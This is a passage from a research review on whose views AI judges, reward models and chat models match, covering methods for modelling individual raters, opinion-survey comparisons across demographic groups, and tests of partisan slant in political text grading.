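Even the small benefit from demographics came mostly from identifying individual raters. It was largest for raters with a combination of age, gender, race and education that nobody else in the test data had, so their demographics worked like an ID number. There was no consistent gain for common combinations, such as White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that people with rare combinations could also have unusual experiences that affect their ratings. But this explanation is less likely because demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone when the model had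 to predict raters it had never seen.

This method needs many labels from each rater. In these datasets, each person had labelled between about 40 and 350 texts on average, depending on the task. The trained model can then predict those people's ratings of new texts, but it can't predict how other members of their groups would rate them.

### Describing a rater's values

A written description of a rater's values can carry over to people the model hasn't seen, as long as each of them labels a few texts. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested a method with two steps:

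1. A language model reads some of a rater's labels and writes a short description of the values that might explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language.
2. A second model, trained on other raters, uses the description to predict the person's remaining labels.

The researchers compared these value profiles with demographics and with the rater's example labels themselves. They measured how much each kind of information improved predictions over knowing nothing about the rater:

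information gained = average loss without it − average loss with it

The loss for one label is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual answer. If *p* rises from 50% to 60%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, a gain of 0.18.

Example labels were the most informative in the four larger datasets. Value profiles kept over 70% of that information in a form people can read. Demographics added little except on a survey of political opinions, where they included party and ideology and did better than value profiles. This agrees with Hu and Collier's finding that profile prompts work best when people's characteristics strongly predict their answers.

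The method can also sort raters into groups that share a value profile. On DICES, two such groups kept 60% of the usable information about raters and predicted their labels better than country did. One group tolerated offensive language and had a narrow idea of toxicity, while the other reacted strongly to negativity and possible harm. When the researchers used four groups instead, all four had a similar demographic mix. This may help explain why race and gender were such weak predictors of how closely GPT-4 matched individual DICES raters.

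Much of the information in these profiles may be about how strict a rater is in general. That is useful for prediction, but a developer could capture it more simply by adding a fixed correction for each person. On DICES, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro helped significantly, but those written by two smaller models did not.

Value profiles need fewer labels than training on each person's ID number. Raters in this study needed at least four labelled texts, two for writing the profile and two for testing it, though most datasets had many more per person. But a few labels can fit several values, so a profile is partly a guess. People also may not want a company to infer their values. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles or write their own.

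### Predicting the votes of a chosen jury

These methods predict what individuals would say but don't settle whose answer should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide. Its system learns to predict how every rater in a dataset would label a new text. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly between four racial groups. The system draws raters who fit the description and combines their predicted votes, then repeats this with other matching raters. It can also show the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

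The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the original rater pool, these juries gave 2.9 times as much representation to non-White people and 31.5 times as much to non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. A developer's choice of raters can therefore matter a great deal in practice, though this result can't establish which jury is right.

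The predictions were also more accurate than those of a standard model trained on combined labels, with an average error of 0.62 for individual jurors compared with 1.05. Some improvement was likely, because the standard model gives the same answer for every juror. But the new system was also better at predicting the combined label, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. Modelling each rater separately can therefore improve a judge even if the developer only wants the majority view.

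Jury learning needs a dataset that keeps each rater's labels separate and records the characteristics developers want to select jurors by. Each juror is a real person whose earlier labels the model was trained on, so the model doesn't have to predict strangers' labels from their demographics. Gordon and colleagues model jurors as individuals, so two Black women on a jury can vote differently.

Small groups are still a problem, because giving a group more seats increases its influence on the result without adding any of its members to the dataset. The representation of non-binary people could have risen 31.5 times only if it started at about 3% or less, so the same few raters may have filled many of the new seats.

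## Survey opinions: whose answers language models and reward models match

Opinion polls can test whose views a model reflects, because pollsters have already asked people thousands of questions and recorded who gave which answer. In recent polls, chat models come somewhat closer to educated and well-off people than to others. Reward models seem to come closer to poorer and less educated people, but the evidence for that is limited. It is also unclear whether a model's poll answers predict how it would grade a text.

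### How a poll becomes a test

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a widely used test called OpinionQA. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. Pew records its respondents' demographics, so the researchers could work out how each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or widowed people, had answered each question. The test has four steps:

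1. Show the model a question with lettered options and no other context.
2. Read off the probability it gives to each letter, leave out any "refused" option, and rescale the rest to add up to 1.
3. Compare these probabilities with a group's answers, using the earth mover's distance score that Occhipinti and colleagues later applied to offensiveness ratings.
4. Average the score over all the questions.

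No model could get a perfect score of 1 with every group, since Democrats and Republicans give different answers about guns.

The nine models in the study came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and are now only of historical interest. Most models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was.

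### The shift after training on human feedback

The base models came closest to moderates and people with low incomes. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closest to liberals and to people with high incomes and more education. The table compares one model of each kind.

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (trained on human feedback) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.111 |
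| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.069 |

The newer model matched every group in the table less well than the base model did. It ended up closest to liberals because its score with them fell least. (The two models may also have differed in more than their feedback training.)

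The general fall occurred because text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to one option on most questions. For example, it gave over 99% to approving of Joe Biden. No large group of people is that united, so such a model scores badly even with people whose most common answer it gives. When the researchers compared it with each group's most common answers instead, its answers looked much closer to those of liberals and moderates.

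The shift fits what OpenAI has published about the raters for InstructGPT, an earlier model. They were mostly young, many had degrees, and almost none were over 65, an age group that all nine models matched poorly. But the raters for OpenAI's commercial models are unknown, so Santurkar and colleagues don't conclude that raters caused the shift. The shift also didn't extend to every subject. For example, text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best on religion.

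On 500 contentious questions, profile prompts moved most models' answers slightly closer to those of the named group, but by roughly the same amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) cites later studies with the same result.

### Groups with evenly spread answers

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) offer a much simpler explanation for many of these findings. They gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, on matters such as sex, income and health insurance. The models favoured whichever option was labelled A. After the researchers shuffled the options and averaged the results, base models gave nearly equal probability to every option, whatever the question. The answers of models with further training varied more, but were still closer to an even split than to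 the American population's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but its answers were nearer to people's than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

As with the base models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested, a model that spreads its probability evenly will look closest to whichever group is most divided, whatever its members think. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives each of them 25%. It scores 0.83 with a group that splits 40/30/20/10, and 0.63 with both a group that splits 70/20/10/0 and a group of the opposite opinion (0/10/20/70).

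The same pattern appears in the Pew polls. Within their categories, low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics gave the most evenly spread answers, and base models matched them best. People over 65 and widowed people gave the least evenly spread answers, and models matched them worst.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal and educated people could also be an artefact of the order and labelling of the options. This explanation is less certain, because Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they shuffled the options.

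### Newer models and European respondents

The shift towards educated and wealthy people shows up again in much newer models. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, gave ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey. They compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. Each model answered every question 20 times in ordinary text, and its most common answer counted. For each respondent and question, the score was

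1 − (distance between the two answers) / (number of options).

Scores were higher for people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and lower for religious people. Some of the gaps were:

- 0.0385 between the people most and least comfortable with their household income
- 0.051 between Protestants and the two lowest-scoring religious groups, Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians
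- 0.0095 between women and men, with women higher.

These differences are small. On a five-option question, a gap of 0.0385 is about a fifth of one step. Much of the religious gap may come from a few topics. Some questions were about gender equality and same-sex couples, and most models either supported equal rights or refused to answer.

Country mattered too. By itself, it predicted how well a model matched a person about as well as the other 15 characteristics combined. (GlobalOpinionQA had earlier extended the method of Santurkar and colleagues to other countries.)

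The overall scores are a poor guide to which model represents people best, because a model that always picks the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's large model tended to pick the middle, and they had the two highest scores. Wightman and colleagues checked whether some groups scored lower only because they gave more extreme answers. They conclude that extreme answers could contribute to the gaps but don't explain the main pattern.

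### Surveying reward models

Reward models don't answer questions, so polling them takes an extra step. For *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) took 493 questions from OpinionQA and paired each one with each of its options in turn, as if the option were a chatbot's reply. The reward model scored every pair. A function called softmax then turned the scores into an opinion distribution:

share of option i = exp(rᵢ) / (sum of exp(r) over all the options),

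where r is the score. With two options, this is the formula that reward models learn from. Elle compared the resulting distributions with the answers of the same 60 groups, again using the earth mover's distance.

The seven reward models, which included UltraRM and Starling, were open models that did well on a leading benchmark at the time. Elle ran them between March and November 2024, and current reward models perform much better.

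How well people's answers matched a reward model's distribution depended mainly on the model. But groups ranked in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models (1 means an identical order). The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low.

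The models agreed more about some characteristics than others:

| Characteristic | Average rank correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Political ideology | 0.69 |
| Region | 0.45 |
| Gender | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

The headline finding about Southerners and less educated people therefore concerns two characteristics on which the models agreed only moderately. For gender, which has only two groups in these data, a correlation of 0.43 means six of the seven models were closer to the same group. For citizenship, five models were closer to one group and two to the other.

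Elle also tried to make the reward models match particular groups more closely with three kinds of profile prompt: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question with the answer filled in. The effects were tiny, and most models matched the group better without a profile. Profile prompts seem even less useful for reward models than for chat models.

### Does a softmax over scores measure an opinion?

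If a reward model's scores predict raters' choices accurately, the softmax estimates the share of raters who would choose each option as the best reply from a chatbot. But people may not want a chatbot to express their own opinion. Someone who firmly supports gun control might still prefer a cautious answer from a chatbot. Reward models are also trained mostly on full replies, so their scores for a bare phrase such as "A very good thing" may be unreliable.

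The distribution also depends on how widely a model spreads its scores. Here are two invented reward models that put the same four options in the same order:

| Scores | Distribution after softmax (%) | Match with a divided group (40/30/20/10) | Match with a united group (85/10/5/0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 45.5, 27.6, 16.7, 10.2 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 4, 2, 0, −2 | 86.5, 11.7, 1.6, 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

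A developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer would get the same result from both models, yet this method matches one to the divided group and the other to the united group. Elle argues that training a chatbot depends on how a reward model ranks answers, not on the scores. That is right for a developer who keeps the top answer, but the comparison with groups of people uses the whole distribution. Elle's check on the prompt format is similarly limited because it covered one survey question and tested only whether the options stayed in the same order.

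The consistent order of the groups could also be the artefact that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe. If a reward model scores the options similarly, the softmax gives a nearly even distribution, which will look closest to the answers of divided groups. Low-income people rank high with the reward models, and their answers in the Pew polls are the most evenly spread of any income group. A dummy reward model that gives every option the same score could test this. If it ranked the groups in much the same order, the correlation of 0.67 would be weak evidence about the models' values.

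Some other evidence suggests that the models don't share an outlook. Elle tested them on StereoSet, which pairs stereotyped sentences with ones that contradict the stereotype. UltraRM consistently preferred the stereotyped sentences, while several of the others showed little preference.

### Why reward models and chat models seem to differ

Reward models look closest to low-income Americans, as base models did, even though chat models trained with reward models look closest to the wealthy and educated. This may be partly because feedback training exaggerates small differences in score. If a reward model scores one option slightly above the others, its softmax distribution is still fairly even, but a chatbot trained to maximise the score may learn to give that option nearly every time. The reward model would then look closest to groups whose answers are divided, and the chatbot to whichever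 group most often chooses the top-scoring option.

Reward models may also keep some of the values of the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained new reward models using the same source and amount of preference data, so raters' choices are not the only source of a reward model's values.

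The two groups of models could have learned from different raters. Neither Elle nor Santurkar and colleagues compared a chat model with the reward model that had trained it, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models more directly, by having open models score pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements. All the models favoured the left-leaning statements on average. Reward models the researchers trained only to prefer true statements to false ones did the same in 11 of 12 cases. These findings give a different impression from Elle's results but don't strictly contradict them, since Southerners and people without degrees hold a wide range of political views. However, comparing statements is closer to how developers use reward models,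 and which side a model favours doesn't depend on how widely its scores are spread.

### Judgments of what is reasonable

Courts often decide whether someone's behaviour was reasonable, a task closer to an AI judge's work than stating an opinion. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people 25 numerical questions of this kind, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount, as the models did, and the rest gave the ideal amount.

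The researchers treated a set of answers to all 25 questions as a profile and used cosine similarity to compare the models' profiles with those of different groups. A similarity of 1 means the same pattern of answers.

| Closer group | Similarity | Other group | Similarity | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or more | 0.706 | Less education | 0.687 | 0.25 |
| White | 0.702 | Not White | 0.686 | 0.22 |
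| Aged 45 or over | 0.706 | Aged 18 to 44 | 0.691 | 0.20 |
| Men | 0.702 | Women | 0.695 | 0.10 |

These gaps are modest. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.25 standard deviations means a random profile from the more educated group would be closer to the models than one from the less educated group about 57% of the time. The figure for the gap between men and women is about 53%.

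All four gaps are statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that they would appear in another sample of people. The researchers built the profiles by drawing answers at random from each group's pool, and judging by the published statistics, they made about 10,000 draws per group. With that many draws, even a tiny difference between the pools is significant. Only about a quarter of the people in the sample were not White. On individual questions, groups of people differed significantly from one another in only three cases.

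The models differed from people much more often than groups of people differed from one another. By the same test, the models tended to give significantly higher or lower answers than people on 19 of the 25 questions. When asked how long the government can reasonably detain an immigrant before deportation, the models gave a median answer of 90 days and people gave 10. For how long an employer can stop a former employee from working for a competitor, the median was 12 months for models and 6 months for people. The models also agreed with one another far more than people did. Almost all of them gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, as if the law set a fixed rule.

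### Do survey answers predict how a judge grades text?

An AI judge grades texts and rarely has to answer a poll, so the opinions it gives in a multiple-choice survey may have little effect on its grades. Santurkar and colleagues raised this problem, and were unsure whether the liberal leaning they measured would appear in open-ended use.

There is good evidence that small models express different values in different formats. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food, to compare the values implied by a model's short decision with those in a longer answer, where the model had to order its arguments from most to least valued. The correlation was weak across five families of small open models, and feedback training improved it only modestly. Some of the inconsistency may come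 from the method, because the order of arguments is a noisy measure of values and GPT-4o had to label the values from a list of 301.

Larger models may answer more consistently. *MillStone* (2025) cites research in which models with at least 34 billion parameters made consistent value judgments across paraphrases, languages and types of question, and were sometimes more consistent than people. The models that Nair and Wang tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so size could explain the contrast. But size doesn't guarantee consistency. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 77% of the questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%.

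Even if a model has stable opinions, they might not affect how it grades. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three AI judges to rate how left-wing or right-wing other models' role-play responses were. It chose judges whose own politics differed, with Grok-4.1 furthest right, GPT-4.1-mini furthest left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. The judges still agreed closely (kappa 0.84 to 0.91), which suggests that a judge's politics have little effect on how left-wing or right-wing it rates a text.

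But high agreement doesn't rule out a bias that all three judges share. On a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning, the judges gave a deliberately balanced text an average score of 15.5, compared with 50.1 for a clearly left-leaning text and −62.3 for a clearly right-leaning one. Identifying a text's politics also depends less on opinion than deciding whether it is fair.

Judges differed more when they rated bias. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), every AI judge found more bias in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model, than in Wikipedia, but the gap was 0.239 for Claude and only 0.041 for Grok. Grok's political leaning or a preference for its own writing could explain its smaller gap.

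None of these studies gave the same judges both a poll and a set of texts to grade, which would directly test whether each judge matches the same groups on both. The nearest substitute is to compare the polls with the earlier results on offensive language, although the models were different. In the polls, newer chat models come closest to people with more education. On offensiveness, most of the instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested came closest to raters who had not gone beyond high school. The education level a model matches in polls therefore seems to be a poor guide to whose toxicity labels it will match as a judge.

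## Political text: do judges agree more with liberal or conservative raters?

There is very little direct evidence on whether AI judges agree more with liberal or conservative raters about political text. Researchers usually compare a judge with an average or consensus of human labels, which hides any difference between the two groups. The indirect evidence is inconsistent. Chat models tend to give liberal answers to polls. But in one test AI judges rated a balanced text as slightly left-wing, and Republicans are more likely than Democrats to see chatbots' answers as left-wing.

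### When raters' politics affect what they read

Raters' politics seem to matter little when a text states a position clearly. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiment with 2,000 people in the Netherlands in 2022 and 2,000 in the United States in 2023. For each of four issues, participants read a sentence about a party and said whether the party was in favour, against or taking no stance.

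The researchers randomly varied whether each sentence named the party or called it "X", and whether the sentence was clear or vague. In the clear version of one American sentence, Republicans want to make immigration more difficult. In the vague version, they say only that many immigrants are crossing the border.

For each participant, the researchers measured ideological distance, the gap between the person's position and the party's on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). Nearly everyone read the clear sentences correctly. Across all the sentences, distance had almost no effect on accuracy. The Dutch estimate was 0.002 per point, so a ten-point gap would change the chance of a correct answer by about 2 percentage points. The results were similar when the researchers replaced distance with whether people had voted for the party or agreed with its position.

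Participants' distance from the party had small effects on how they judged vague sentences, but these depended on the country and on what counted as correct. Under a strict rule, where the correct answer was "no stance", Dutch participants furthest from the party were about 10 points more likely to be right than those closest to it. Under a more lenient rule, which accepted a reasonable guess at the party's position, Americans furthest from the party did about 5 points worse.

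People with more political knowledge were more often correct in the Netherlands but less often correct in the United States. One possible reason is that people who know a party's position read it into vague sentences, although the formal tests gave only mixed support for this explanation.

Van der Velden and colleagues warn that a politically lopsided team of raters could produce biased labels, because vague statements are common in political text. Their results suggest that the bias would be modest, at least for this task, in which raters judged what a sentence meant. A rater's opinions probably matter more when judging whether a text is fair or offensive.

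### How Democrats and Republicans rate chatbots' answers

In the largest study of perceived slant, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth asked Americans to judge chatbots' answers to political questions. The researchers asked 24 models from eight companies 30 questions on subjects such as the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Respondents compared two answers at a time and said whether one, both or neither was biased, and in which direction.

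According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, both groups saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

The parties differed more about how strong the slant was, with Republicans seeing a stronger one. Republicans saw it in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The difference was clearer when the researchers repeated the study in late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats in each of the five major models, and that Democrats saw a left-wing slant in only three.

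Models also varied a great deal. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives the scores for two of them, with negative numbers meaning a slant towards Democrats:

| Model | Average slant | Topics slanted towards Democrats | Topics slanted towards Republicans | Topics with no slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | −0.17 | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | 6 | 3 | 21 |

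These averages combine respondents from both parties, so a judge that matched them perfectly would find more left-wing slant than Democrats do and less than Republicans do.

Democrats and Republicans could agree that a model such as o3 leans left overall and still disagree about many of its answers. To test a judge, a developer would need to know how often a Democrat and a Republican give the same verdict on the same pair of answers, because that rate is the human ceiling for agreement across the parties.

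Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that people saw as unslanted. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted toward their own side higher than the other party did, but still below the unslanted ones.

The researchers also had language models judge the slant of the answers. Hall writes that the models' grades often differed from Americans' perceptions, and Grimmer told Fox Business that models can't assess bias the way the respondents could. Neither gives a figure or says whether the models' grades were further from Republicans' ratings or Democrats'. The respondents' ratings would be a good basis for comparing AI judges with each party.

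### Judges are rarely tested on each party separately

Almost no studies seem to report a judge's agreement with liberal and conservative raters separately, whether the task is toxicity, hate speech, stance or political slant. Sap and colleagues came close when they tested Perspective against raters split by attitudes such as traditionalism, but Perspective is a much older kind of judge. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), the four-dataset analysis described earlier, gives results by gender, race and education. The gap exists partly because few datasets record raters' politics.

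Researchers do check judges of political text against people, but usually in ways that can't reveal a partisan gap:

- *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared five models with average human ratings of 250 news segments. Agreement was high, and even the two weakest models accounted for about 75% of the variance in the ratings.
- *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average score from three AI judges with the average from three volunteers in the researchers' own lab. The correlation was 0.63 across 100 chatbot responses, which came from the part of the study where the AI judges agreed least with one another.
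- *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) used labels for 9,830 articles from AllSides, which rates news as left, centre or right. A team of in-house experts settles each label by consensus.
- *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between a Llama model's labels for 60 documents and those of one annotator.

A judge's high agreement with the average rating is good evidence that it can tell Fox News from MSNBC, but much weaker evidence of how it rates borderline texts, where liberals and conservatives are most likely to disagree. Three volunteers from one university lab may also have similar politics, and a consensus label doesn't show which experts initially disagreed with it.

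Some studies can work even if the judge is partisan. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) studied 160 American ChatGPT users just before the midterms. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 to +3. In preliminary results, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party when ChatGPT could use its memory of earlier conversations.

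If the judges rated every answer half a point too far left, the error would cancel out, because the study compares answers with memory on and off. But if the judges detected Republican slant more readily than Democratic slant, personalisation would look stronger for Republicans than for Democrats.

Telling a judge which political side to take can make its judgments partisan. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) gave language models political personas and asked them to detect hate speech. The models judged criticism of their persona's side more harshly than criticism of the other side. Real partisans may do the same, but persona prompts can exaggerate differences between groups, so a developer would still have to compare the models' judgments with real partisans' labels.

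### How to read a gap between the parties

Suppose someone ran the missing test and found that a judge agreed with liberal raters 78% of the time and conservative raters 70% of the time (invented numbers). The gap could come from a liberal bias in the judge, or from conservatives in the pool agreeing less with one another. The table shows two possible pools.

| Invented figures | Liberals | Conservatives | Difference |
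|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with the group | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
| Agreement within the group, pool 1 | 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| Agreement within the group, pool 2 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

In pool 1, the judge falls 2 points short of the human ceiling for liberals and 1 point short for conservatives. It matches each group about as well as another member of that group would, so the 8-point gap mostly reflects differences in how much members of each group agree with each other. In pool 2, the judge falls 2 points short for liberals and 10 points short for conservatives, which is good evidence that it represents conservatives less well.

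As with any human ceiling, the comparison works only if all the figures use the same measure.

A low ceiling also doesn't prove that a judge is fair. Conservatives in pool 1 might disagree with each other because the group combines libertarians and religious traditionalists, and the judge might match only the libertarians. The judge's errors might also nearly all go in one direction, with the judge calling a text "fair" when a conservative called it "biased". That would be a problem even if the agreement figures looked fine. Developers should therefore check the direction of the errors as well as their number.

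Small tests can't settle whether judges agree more with liberal or conservative raters either. With 250 independent ratings from each group, an 8-point gap has a margin of error of almost 8 points. The true margin would be wider if a few people supplied most of the ratings.

### Party names change the labels

An AI judge may label the same sentence differently depending on which party it thinks wrote it. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) tested this by repeating with language models an experiment first run with human coders. They gave four models 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, each in five versions, of which four named a party and one named none. The models labelled each version's attitude to immigration as positive, negative or neutral.

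The table shows how much each party's name changed the chance of a "positive" or "negative" label, compared with no name.

| Party named | Position | Change in "positive" labels | Change in "negative" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | Left | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats | Centre-left | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| Freedom Party | Far right | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

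The name of the centre-right People's Party also made the labels more negative, but the effect was small and significant in only some versions of the analysis. In the original experiment, ten human coders reacted to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party but not to those of the two centrist parties.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence models more than people. In the same type of regression, naming the Greens raised the chance of a "positive" label by about 46 points for models and 22 points for people. Some of this difference may come from the method, because the researchers set the models to answer as predictably as possible and took the majority of ten runs. More consistent labels make the same influence look larger in this type of regression. The 14-point effect in the table comes from a simpler regression that doesn't give each statement its own baseline.

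Using the party's name isn't necessarily a mistake. One of the statements calls for a "modern and objective immigration policy", which probably means something different when the Greens say it than when the Freedom Party does. A researcher might want the judge to use the party's name if the goal is to learn what the party intends, but not if it is to learn what the sentence says.

GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders also depended on the party name attached to the statements. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 when the statements carried the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 when they carried the Freedom Party's. The Llama models showed little difference. A GPT-4o judge validated mostly on centre-left text could therefore be much less reliable on far-right text. This result doesn't show that GPT-4o agrees more with left-wing coders, because it concerns the politics of the text's supposed author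 rather than the coder's.

Hiding party names is an easy precaution, but it probably wouldn't remove a partisan gap between raters. In the experiments by van der Velden and colleagues, it made people about 15 points more likely to label vague sentences correctly under the strict rule. It didn't reduce the small effects of the raters' ideology.

### Agreement with Supreme Court justices

Supreme Court votes offer another indirect test, because justices appointed by presidents of different parties rule on the same cases. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 40 models to rule on 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 and compared their answers with the votes of 16 justices. Individual votes were available for 1,444 of the cases.

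Most models agreed about equally often with Democratic and Republican appointees. This is weak evidence of neutrality, because many of the court's decisions are unanimous or nearly so. Suppose the two groups of justices vote the same way in 80% of cases, and a model takes the liberal side in 60% of the rest. Its rates of agreement with the two groups would differ by only 4 percentage points (20% × (60% − 40%)), even though it clearly leans liberal when the groups disagree.

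The researchers also used a statistical method that places justices and models on a line from liberal to conservative, based on who votes with whom. Divisive cases affect these placements more. Every model shown was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderate conservatives.

Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models that appeared further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson, was by far the smallest in the study. It was also the only model whose answers were not largely consistent when the researchers changed the order of the options, so its extreme position may reflect erratic answers more than liberal ones.

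The models' political positions also depended on the role they were given. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked them to answer 46 policy questions as American voters, every model's answers fell on the Democratic side. GLM 5 Turbo and Nemotron 3 120B were among the most liberal models as voters, but among the closest to the centre as Supreme Court justices. If a model's position can change this much between roles, its answers to policy questions are probably a poor guide to how it will grade political text.

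Further training of the base models seems to cause much of the lean toward Democrats in the voter test. In three model families, the base models were mostly near the political centre, while the instruction-tuned versions were close to strong Democrats. This fits the earlier OpinionQA results, in which OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closest to liberals.

### Why a balanced text can score as left-wing

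The AI judges in *PoliticsBench* gave a balanced response a left-leaning score of 15.5, compared with 50.1 for a left-wing response and −62.3 for a right-wing one. The balanced response was therefore more than 20 points to the left of the midpoint between the two partisan scores, which is about −6.

Rating balanced text as left-leaning could suggest that the judges are conservative rather than liberal. A liberal judge whose neutral point matched its own leaning would tend to rate balanced text as right-leaning. A judge that rates it as left-leaning is closer to the Republicans in the Stanford study, who saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did.

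The rubric is another possible explanation. Instead of rating left and right directly, the judges scored ten traits, five liberal and five conservative, which the researchers then weighted and combined. Egalitarianism counts as liberal and deference to authority as conservative. "Nuanced pragmatism" also appears to count as liberal, and "moral certainty" as conservative. A balanced response shows more nuance than certainty, so it could score as left-wing even if the judge is fair.

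The choice of zero point changes how far left or right the tested models appear. Seven of the eight had average scores between about 25 and 39, where positive scores lean left, and Grok scored −8. If the balanced response's score of 15.5 is treated as neutral instead, Claude is only about 9 points to the left, Llama is 23 points to the left, and Grok is 23 points to the right. But one balanced response is weak evidence for where zero should be, and the researchers calibrated the judges with three control texts rather than with human raters. Having liberals and conservatives rate the same texts would help show whether the 15.5 comes from the judges or from the rubric.

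### The graders that OpenAI and Anthropic use

AI companies now use AI judges to measure political bias in their own chatbots. In their main reports on these tests, OpenAI and Anthropic give no evidence that their judges agree equally well with liberals and conservatives.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

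- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers it wrote to illustrate its own standards of objectivity. OpenAI reports no comparison with outside raters and no results by party. Agreement with the reference answers can show that the grader applies OpenAI's rules, but not that Democrats and Republicans would consider the same answers fair.

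The difference could matter in practice. OpenAI's test and the Stanford study both included o3. OpenAI reports a worst-case bias score of 0.138 for o3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and describes bias in its models as infrequent and mild. But respondents in the Stanford study saw o3 as slanted towards Democrats on 27 of 30 topics. Both results could be right, since a model's answers can be slightly slanted on almost every topic, and the studies used different questions and definitions. Still, people may see a model as slanted even when OpenAI's grader gives it a low bias score.

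OpenAI also found that strongly worded liberal questions made its models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. The models' answers could really differ in this way, or the grader could be better at spotting bias in one direction. Ratings from people in both parties would help distinguish these explanations.

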